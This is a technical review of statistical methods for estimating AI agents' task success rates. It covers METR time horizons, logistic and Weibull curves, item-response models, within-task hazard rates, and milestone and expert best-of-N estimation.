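- drop the formula altogether and average the success rate over tasks of similar length

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. Estimates generally changed less for other models, whose horizons were further from the edge of the suite's range of task lengths. Nearly all the alternative estimates fell within METR's confidence intervals, but those intervals were already very wide.

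### Predicting results the model has not seen

A flexible curve can fit the existing data closely by following noise in the results, so Barry compared the curves using cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from the fit. For each agent and each task family, he fitted the curve without that family, predicted the agent's success on it, and compared the prediction with the actual results. He left out whole families because results within a family are correlated.

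The logistic curve with one slope for all agents had the lowest error, both in likelihood and in squared error. Barry had started by pulling each agent's slope towards the average. The more strongly he pulled, the better the predictions became, until all agents had the same slope. The apparent differences in slope between agents seem to be mostly noise, at least with about 230 tasks.

If so, an 80% horizon adds almost no information to the 50% horizon, because the ratio between them is the same for every agent. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope lowers the 50% horizon to a little over 8 hours and raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 96.

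Barry also examined errors in the human times. He added more random error to the times, refitted the curves, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. The results for Opus 4.6 are below. The unadjusted figures follow from the percentage changes he reported.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, adjusted for errors in human times | 80% horizon | 80% horizon, adjusted |
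|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, predictions × 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

After the adjustment, the four methods nearly agree. The shared-slope estimate barely changes, which is another point in that method's favour, since it seems to give about the same answer whether or not the human times are accurate. But the adjustment is unreliable. In Barry's simulations, adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the 50% horizon and sometimes more than doubled it, so the extrapolation could easily be off by hours.

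Other corrections raise the horizons instead. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Someone who applied only one of these adjustments would conclude that METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was much too high (Barry's) or too low (ErnestScribbler's).

### Letting tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

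METR's formula gives an agent the same chance of success on any two tasks that take humans the same time, which is clearly wrong for some tasks. Kwa and colleagues noticed that two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while using tests sparingly. Agents did badly whenever they had no easy way to check their answers, and human time doesn't account for that difficulty.

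Item-response theory, a set of methods that statisticians developed for exams, offers a way to deal with such tasks. An examiner who knows only that a student got 60% cannot tell whether the student was good or the paper was easy. Item-response models estimate both at once, by looking at which students got which questions right. In a standard version, the chance that a student answers a question correctly is

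p = σ(b(ability − difficulty)),

where b is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Applied to AI, the agents are the students and the tasks are the questions. A ten-minute task that nearly every agent fails would get a high difficulty, whatever its human time.

METR's model is related to this one. It sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of its human time instead of estimating it, so an agent's ability becomes the logarithm of its time horizon. It also gives a slope to each agent, where the exam model gives one to each question. With these changes, adding a new agent doesn't alter the old agents' scores, and the model needs far fewer parameters because there are many more tasks than agents. Most importantly, the results are in minutes and hours. Abilities in an ordinary item-response model have no natural unit, because adding the same amount to every ability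 and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tried to keep the hours while dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In their simpler model, the log-odds of success are

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t).

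Each agent has its own ability, α, but all agents share the slope β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty. The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, which never turns downwards. If f were a straight line, the model would reduce to the logistic curve with a shared slope. Barry had also tried splines, without success. Nguyen and Fithian think he probably failed because he fitted a separate spline to each agent, which left little data for each curve.

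Their fuller model is a true item-response model, in which every task has its own difficulty, equal to f(log t) plus one random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. Repeated runs by one agent on one task tend to agree. 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if all runs were independent and the shared-slope curve gave the correct probabilities. The fuller model therefore gives repeated runs on the same task less influence.

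In both models, the estimated f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI agents, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult on average than a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. They don't establish why f is nearly flat there. The time people spend reading instructions may contribute, because on short tasks it adds minutes to the human time without making the task harder for an agent.

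To compare the models, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with two general measures of error and two direct tests of the 50% and 80% horizons. In the 80% test, for instance, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one, and a correctly placed horizon minimises the average penalty. They used each of the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, which made 12 comparisons. Both spline models did better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12, and the shared-slope logistic did better than METR's original model on 11.

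Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of these agents' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the spline models and the logistic curve nearly coincide, so this work is a better guide to how far AI had come by 2024 than to what the latest systems can do. For most individual agents, the intervals were too wide to show a clear advantage for the spline models, and the evidence for them comes from pooling all 26 agents.

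The flat stretch also affects what METR's horizons measure. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates from their fuller model, and these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's method seems to rank agents very well by overall ability on the suite. But where difficulty doesn't rise with human time, METR's horizon isn't really the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The same could be true above 30 hours, where difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate. This matters in practice because Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026.

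### Typical tasks and average tasks

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "an 80% horizon of one hour" can mean either that the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that its success rate averages 80% over one-hour tasks of all difficulties. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% but can give very different horizons at 80%.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that, at any given length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as hard for the agent as typical tasks ten times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long. The agent has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 1.5 on each kind of task taken separately. On typical tasks, its 80% horizon is 127 minutes. At that length, it succeeds on 99% of runs at the easy tasks and 11% at the hard ones, so its average across all three kinds is 63%. The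 hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it, because a success rate of 80% can rise by only 20 points but can fall by 80.

The average success rate reaches 80% when tasks are 38 minutes long, a length at which the agent solves nearly all the typical tasks and almost half the hard ones. If the hard and easy tasks differed from typical ones by a factor of 20 instead of ten, the 80% horizon for the average would drop to 20 minutes, while the 80% horizon for typical tasks would stay at 127 minutes. The 50% horizon would be 320 minutes with either factor, because at that length the gains on easy tasks exactly cancel the losses on hard ones.

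Real tasks of similar length can differ widely in how often an agent solves them. GPT-5 always solved some tasks with lengths near its 50% horizon and never solved others. If an 80% horizon is based on the average success rate across tasks, it has to be at a length where fewer than a fifth of the tasks are ones the agent never solves.

METR's 80% horizon is closer to the average. The logistic fit uses every run on every task of a given length and has no term for unusual difficulty, so variation between tasks makes the slope shallower. Nguyen and Fithian also define the horizon as an average, and their fuller model calculates it explicitly by averaging the predicted success rate over all the difficulties that a new task of that length might have.

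The average is also more useful to someone with a new one-hour task who can't tell whether it is one of the hard ones. Someone who could recognise the hard tasks in advance would do better to use the figure for a typical task. The average 80% horizon is probably somewhat too low, because a three-hour task that METR has mistakenly listed at one hour looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. Barry guesses that accurate human times would raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, though he thinks anything from no change to a 50% increase is possible.

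## Whether the risk of failure stays constant through a task

METR's logistic curve relates an agent's success rate to the length of a task without describing how runs go wrong. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machine parts last, offers a way to do that. Its central quantity is the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given no failure so far. An agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

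P(t) = e^(−Λ(t)),

where Λ(t) is the hazard added up from the start of the task to minute t. Two agents with the same total have the same success rate, even if one faces most of its risk at the start and the other at the end.

The minutes are human time, so an agent is 30 minutes into a task when it has done the work that would take a person 30 minutes. Counting the agent's own actions would be misleading, since a run often takes many actions because it is going badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of repeated failures that turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

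### A constant risk per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest possible hazard, a constant one, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His argument has three premises:

1. A task is a series of subtasks, and longer tasks contain more of them.
2. The agent has to succeed at every subtask, so failing any one of them fails the whole task.
3. The chance of failing a subtask depends only on how long it would take a person. It doesn't depend on where the subtask comes in the series or on what happened earlier.

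If all three hold, it makes no difference how finely someone divides the work. An hour carries the same risk as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks. With a constant hazard of λ per minute, the total hazard is λt, and

P(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), where h = (ln 2)/λ.

A constant risk of failure is the continuous version of a chain of independent steps. Under this assumption, the agent's 50% time horizon, h, is also its half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent that has got through h minutes of a task has a 50% chance of getting through the next h minutes. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

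If the hazard is constant, the half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If horizons double every seven months, as METR then estimated, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

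Ord's evidence was fairly limited. He drew exponential curves over METR's published charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as the logistic curves, while using one parameter instead of two. He did not compare the fits formally, and he called the results only suggestive. Even a good fit would support the premises only indirectly, since other processes can produce a roughly exponential curve.

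The success rate of the people METR timed fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord offers two explanations in his Forethought essay. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or each person may have a constant hazard that differs from other people's. In the second case, the average success rate would fall more slowly than an exponential because the most capable people account for most of the successes on long tasks.

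### What the choice of curve does to a forecast

A Weibull curve, the standard next step up in survival analysis, lets the hazard change during a task:

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if the shape parameter, k, is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. When k is 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the agent's progress through the task doubles.

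Below are the predictions of three curves that agree at the 50% horizon.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 80% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For an agent with a five-hour horizon, the last two rows represent tasks of 20 and 50 hours. The longest task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes 30 hours, so a prediction for 50 hours depends entirely on the choice of curve, which can change the predicted success rate from one run in a thousand to one in five.

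Part of the gap between the Weibull and logistic columns comes from using 0.6 for both, because it doesn't mean quite the same thing in each model. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.83 is as steep at the 50% horizon as this Weibull curve. It predicts 24% at four times the horizon and 13% at ten times, so the two curves would still differ by a factor of two on the longest tasks.

### Fits that suggest a falling hazard

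In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found a shape parameter significantly below 1 for every model. This changed Ord's mind. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February, he concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life. They do better than his original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

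Most agents' shapes were near 0.6 and had changed little as models improved. The improvement had come from a lower hazard throughout the task. The timed people had a shape of about 0.37, so a person would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to the human one, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. Hamilton's estimate for it was about the same as for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy.

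Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's logistic curve, and the logistic fitted slightly better. Although the fits were close, the 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but his main conclusion was that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

A logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less also has a hazard that falls with task length, so Hamilton's finding doesn't depend much on choosing the Weibull. What the finding implies about an agent partway through a task is a separate question.

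### Easy and hard tasks in one average

In the November 2026 preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao argues that no such curve can show a falling hazard within tasks. METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths, so the curve compares success on one-hour tasks with success on different tasks that take eight hours. Tasks of equal length can carry different risks per minute, and Ord noted in 2025 that these differences could make the hazard appear to fall.

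Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent's half-life is 1 hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones, and its hazard stays constant throughout each task. A researcher who can't tell the two groups apart sees only the average across both, and the last column is calculated from that average.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
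|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 20% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 7% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 4% |

The average hazard across tasks appears to fall to about a sixth of its starting value, even though the hazard within each task stays constant. Nearly all the agent's successes at eight hours are on easy tasks, so the average by then is close to the low hazard of those tasks.

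Zhao proves a more general result by giving each task its own difficulty, Z, which multiplies a Weibull hazard:

chance of success = e^(−Z(t/s)^k).

Here s is a constant that sets the time scale, and k describes how the hazard changes within a task. The slope of METR's logistic curve, β, describes how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones. With a suitable spread of difficulties, any k of at least β can produce a curve with slope β, but a smaller k cannot. A slope of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). Only a slope above 1 would determine the direction, because k would then also have to exceed 1, which means a rising hazard. A Weibull fit has the same limitation. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, below the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for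 leading models.

The simulation shows that a mixture could explain Hamilton's results, not that it does. Both explanations give the same curve, so they predict the same success rate for a single run on a new task from the same mix. Their predictions for a second attempt differ greatly. In the example above, the agent completes 45% of four-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally difficult and the hazard fell, a retry after a failure would also succeed 45% of the time. With two groups, a failure suggests that the task is hard, so a retry succeeds only 18% of the time.

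### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help distinguish these explanations. If the one-hour tasks in the example were all equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed 53% of the time (73% squared). If they were instead a mix of hard and easy tasks, both runs would succeed on 25% of the hard tasks and 92% of the easy ones, or 58% on average.

That 58% is also the success rate for a single run on two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, two separate one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a long run is more dangerous than a fresh first hour, so two short runs are safer than one run of twice the length. If it falls, two short runs are riskier. In Zhao's model, two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as one run succeeds at length

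2^(1/k) × t.

The multiplier is 4 when the shape parameter k is 0.5, 2 when the hazard is constant (k = 1), and about 1.4 when k is 2. A researcher can therefore estimate k by measuring how far apart the one-run and two-run curves are.

Zhao applied this method to METR's public results, using 33 models from the original suite and 20 from Time Horizon 1.1, with some overlap in tasks and runs. An estimate of 1/k above 1 would indicate a falling hazard. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval entirely above 1, but this doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

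The strongest models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, showed some evidence of a rising hazard. For all five in the original data, the interval for 1/k was entirely below 1. For GPT-5, 1/k was about 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs about as often as it succeeded in a single run on tasks 23% longer. Under a constant hazard, those tasks would have to be twice as long. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard predicts a factor of 4.

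The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used every pair of runs, but only five had enough pairs from separate batches, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten models had an interval below 1. On tasks with estimated times, none of the six models with enough data did either. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved closer to 1. The median of 1/k over all eligible models was 0.66 for the full set of tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones, although the three figures cover somewhat different sets of models. Because the result weakens this much when the source of the human times changes, it may have more to do with those times than with the agents.

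The reanalysis also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task have to be independent of one another, apart from sharing its difficulty. If a software fault affects several runs that METR started together, they will agree too often, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem, but not a fault that lasts across batches.
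- The mix of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length. METR's suite goes from quick questions to research problems, so this is doubtful. The count of strong models with intervals below 1 did not change when Zhao dropped SWAA, METR's set of tasks that take seconds.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to run more often must not have depended on difficulty in a way that varies with length. In one of Zhao's calculations, violating this assumption moved the estimate of 1/k from 1 to 1.73.
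- The success curve across tasks has to be logistic. A more flexible version gave intervals too wide to be useful.
- A long task has to behave like a short one that continues for longer.

The last assumption matters most for interpreting the result, because without it, a shape above 1 means only that a task's risk grows faster than its human time. The agent might be accumulating mistakes, or eight-hour tasks might be more than eight times as hard as one-hour tasks from the start. The work is a single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

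### Making one task longer

Experiments that lengthen the same task avoid the problem of comparing different tasks. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had five models repeat a simple operation a varying number of times without tools. In the easiest version, the model moved each letter in a string one place along the alphabet. In the others, it added two long numbers or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. For each length, the researchers usually set 100 problems and counted only completely correct answers.

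A constant error rate per step would give exponential decay. The results ruled that out for all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high on short strings and then collapsed much faster than an exponential, at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 steps. Several curves described the collapse about equally well, but a stretched exponential, also called a Weibull curve, fit best on 14 of the 19. Its shape parameter has to be above 1 to produce this collapse, whereas Hamilton's fits across different tasks gave values below 1.

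This experiment doesn't show that errors become more common towards the end of an answer. Hou and colleagues scored each answer as a whole, so a long string might instead cause more errors from the first letter onwards. Locating the errors requires scoring each step, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-total experiment.

To find out why accuracy fell from turn to turn, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with every earlier mistake corrected, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the record had no mistakes, but even they did worse as the researchers inserted more.

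Hazard is the risk of failing given no failure so far, so only the test with a clean record measures the hazard of a first mistake. For the very large models, that hazard stayed close to zero for 100 turns. Past mistakes can raise the hazard of failing a whole task only if the agent can continue after a mistake, as it usually can in software work. Models that don't reason before answering became less sensitive to past mistakes when old turns were removed from the record.

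Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's hazard was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. But the additions can be done in any order, so they may be easier than a task in which each step depends on the result of the last.

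The hazard can also differ between parts of the same step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning mode turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Across 20 runs, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Its errors on the current record, including addition errors, showed no clear rise. But the hazard of misjudging whether a code was new rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

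The job became harder as the ledger went on because there was more to remember, so even that increase doesn't show that the model got worse at an unchanged job. Repeats after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in the ledger, and the model missed many of them. Among repeats after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also reported new codes as old ones 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first.

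The counter was reliable only while nothing disturbed it. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. In another test, he added 10 to the counter in the model's own record, and the model continued from the wrong number every time. A reminder of the correct count before each record corrected the model within two steps in all 20 runs. Whether an early mistake ruins a long run can therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

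Models fail in other ways on longer and more realistic tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four areas, including web browsing and databases, by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten instructions made up a larger share of the failures, which is hard to reconcile with a constant risk per minute. But their method adds goals and decisions along with steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

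*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the opposite pattern from the letter strings. It tests agents on chains of up to 20 subtasks that involve calling other software. Averaged across all models and nine sets of chains, agents completed about 84% of two-link chains and 74% of 20-link chains. If the hazard were constant, a success rate of 84% on two links would fall to 18% on 20. The high success rate on long chains may be partly due to the scoring, which doesn't recheck every intermediate result. The average also combines different models and workflows, so the more reliable combinations could make the hazard seem to fall, as the easy tasks do in the two-group example.

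Zhao proposes separating these effects for realistic work by running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task, such as the first hour of a project, the first four hours, and all sixteen hours. Planting mistakes in some of those runs would also show how often agents recover.

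## Estimating success from the stages of a task

Researchers who divide a task into stages can measure how far an agent gets, even if it never finishes. If they record only whether it finishes, a series of failures tells them little about its success rate. An agent that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 31% (the one-sided 97.5% upper limit), because an agent with that rate would fail all ten runs one time in 40. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 370 failures in a row. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000, a rate that may still matter for a dangerous task, takes about 37,000.

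### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach in 2024. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, set out its steps:

1. Divide the task into milestones, which are intermediate stages that every successful run must pass in a fixed order.
2. Start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The starting state can come from a human-written solution or from one of the agent's own successful runs.
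3. Run the agent several times from each starting point and record the share of runs that pass the stage.
4. Multiply the shares.

For a task with n stages, the estimate is

P(finish) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1 passed) × … × P(stage n | stage n − 1 passed).

Suppose a task has two stages, each with a 5% success rate, so the agent succeeds in one run in 400. In 100 runs of the whole task, about 95 would end in the first stage and provide no data on the second, and there is a 78% chance that none would succeed. Running each stage separately 100 times would produce about five successes at each. If p is the overall success rate and pᵢ is the success rate at stage i, the variance of the estimate is p²(1/p − 1)/N for N runs of the whole task and roughly p² Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)/N for N runs of each stage. Here, 1/p − 1 is 399 and the sum is 38, so testing the stages separately cuts the variance to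 about a tenth. The total cost is similar because each stage is only part of the task.

The method's most striking results come from agents that fail at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) revisits "Implement paper", a task with four milestones from Phuong and colleagues. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Multiplying the four observed success rates gives zero, which is clearly too confident. Phuong and colleagues instead assumed that, before testing, the true success rate at each milestone was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. They then calculated that there was at least a 97.5% probability that the chance of finishing a complete run was below 1 in 2,700.

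Forty failed runs of the whole task could not have produced a limit nearly that low. With the same starting assumption, ten failures put the upper limit for a single stage at 28%, and multiplying four of those limits gives about 1 in 150. The published limit is even lower because Phuong and colleagues treated the four rates as independent, and independent rates are unlikely to all be near their upper limits.

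Both reductions depend on the stages being independent. Suppose instead that in a few runs the agent finds an approach that works for every stage, and that in all other runs it fails whichever stage it starts from. An agent that reached stage two on its own would then always pass it, while one that a researcher placed there would usually fail. Forty failures on separate stages would be no more informative than forty failures on the whole task, and the upper limit would be about 9%. The independence assumption therefore lowers the limit by a factor of more than 200.

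Partial dependence between stages can also cause large errors. An agent might find a workable approach in 5% of runs, pass each of the four stages 90% of the time in those runs, and fail every stage in the rest. It would finish about one run in 30. Each test of a single stage would succeed 4.5% of the time, so multiplying the four rates would give an estimate of about 1 in 240,000. All forty tests would fail about one time in six.

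### Checking the method against known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes complete, so they could compare its estimates with measured success rates. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and mathematics problems. The researchers chose tasks in which each stage depended on the one before, which should favour the method. For each task, they did 100 complete runs and another 100 runs per milestone, starting each later milestone from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous one.

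The agent had to submit an answer at every milestone, and the researchers scored the complete runs in two ways. Strict scoring required the correct answer at every milestone, in order. Outcome scoring counted only the final answer, which is usually what matters in practice. The last column of the table below gives results for a second method, expert best-of-N.

| Task | Milestones | Success, final answer only | Success, every milestone | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of estimate | Expert best-of-N |
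|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 25% | 20% | 18% | 23% | 0.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 29% | 27% | 25% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 40% | 30% | 36% | 45% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 48% | 38% | 32% | 40% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76% | 72% | 67% | 75% | 13.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 79% | 46% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
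| Freon volume | 2 | 91% | 58% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 2 | 95% | 73% | 77% | 84% | 5.5% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

The measured rate fell outside the estimate's interval on only one task with strict scoring, but on seven with outcome scoring. All seven of those estimates were too low. Two of the seven misses, on marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, were by less than two percentage points, which sampling error in 100 runs could easily explain. The misses on freon volume and the scavenger hunt were far too large to be explained by sampling error.

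On both of those tasks, 33 of the 100 complete runs reached the correct final answer without passing every milestone as the researchers had defined it. The milestone method counts only one route through a task, so it omits the chance of succeeding by another. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in realistic work. Someone debugging a large program can often fix the faults in several orders, and a fixed list of milestones would exclude most of those orders.

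The choice of starting state can also cause errors. On the agent script task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their poor solutions made the second milestone harder for runs that continued from them. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate under strict scoring was 1%, so the first estimate was much too low and the second was much too high.

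Nine of the ten tasks had outcome success rates of at least 25%, but the method is meant for tasks that agents almost never finish. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the error is when success is very rare. Missing routes and dependence between stages could matter more in those cases, because when the stage probabilities multiply to a tiny number, a route left out of the estimate could easily be the most likely way to succeed.

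### Letting an expert choose the next step

For agents that cannot pass a stage, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and the tester sorts them by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. The agent carries out that action, and the process repeats until the task ends.

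The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. If the expert picks action number i, the method charges log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimated chance of success by

1/(i(i + 1)).

The formula gives 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list, these fractions add up to 1, so they form a valid probability distribution. But they don't depend on how often the model would choose a useful action unaided. If 15 of 16 possible actions would work, an unaided model picking one at random would get through that step about 94% of the time, while the formula gives at most 50%.

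Højmark and colleagues did three guided runs on each of their ten tasks, with 16 possible actions at every step. All ten estimates were below the actual success rates and showed little relation to them. In the simplest task, "double then double", the agent only has to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. The formula gives about that value, 1/256, if the expert accepts the first action at each of eight steps.

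The total bits of help an agent needs on a task can't be reliably converted into a success rate. Adding a trivial last step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", barely changes the agent's real chance of success but adds at least one bit to the total. With enough trivial steps, the easy task has the same total as a very hard one, even though their success rates are completely different.

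Expert best-of-N can still help show whether an agent could do something with help, and where it needs that help. It also works on tasks that have no natural milestones. But it is much worse than the milestone method at estimating an unaided success rate, and it needs an expert to read several possible actions at every step. Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing from methods for simulating rare events in physics and engineering instead.

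### What a failed attempt erases

A limit on the success rate of one complete run is not enough for someone deciding whether to release an agent, because users can try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study what a record of only failures implies about success over many attempts, where an attempt is one try at one stage. They find that the answer depends heavily on how much progress each failure erases.

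With a full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it has to pass all the stages in an unbroken sequence. If progress is kept, a failure costs only the attempt, and the agent can finish by passing one stage now and another much later. For k stages that each have a small success rate p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is approximately

- B pᵏ with a full reset
- (Bp)ᵏ/k! if progress is kept.

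With four stages, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. These approximations hold only while success is unlikely.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied the idea to the "Implement paper" record, which has ten failures at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the highest success rate that all four milestones could share is 8.8%. The table shows what their model implies at that rate.

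| Attempts | Highest chance of finishing, full reset | Highest chance of finishing, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98% |
| 169 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

After the same forty failures, the risk can therefore stay below 1% for 169 attempts with a full reset, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the 169 to 185. The limit is 166 when counted in complete runs from the beginning. This is close to the number of attempts because an agent this weak usually fails at the first stage, so most of its runs are a single attempt.

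Many real tasks fall between the two cases. A programmer who saves a working version after the third stage of a four-stage job never has to repeat those three stages. An agent with enough attempts will almost certainly get through any short stretch between saved points, so failures there offer little reassurance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that when success is rare, it is most efficient to run nearly all the tests on the longer stretches, divided equally among their stages.

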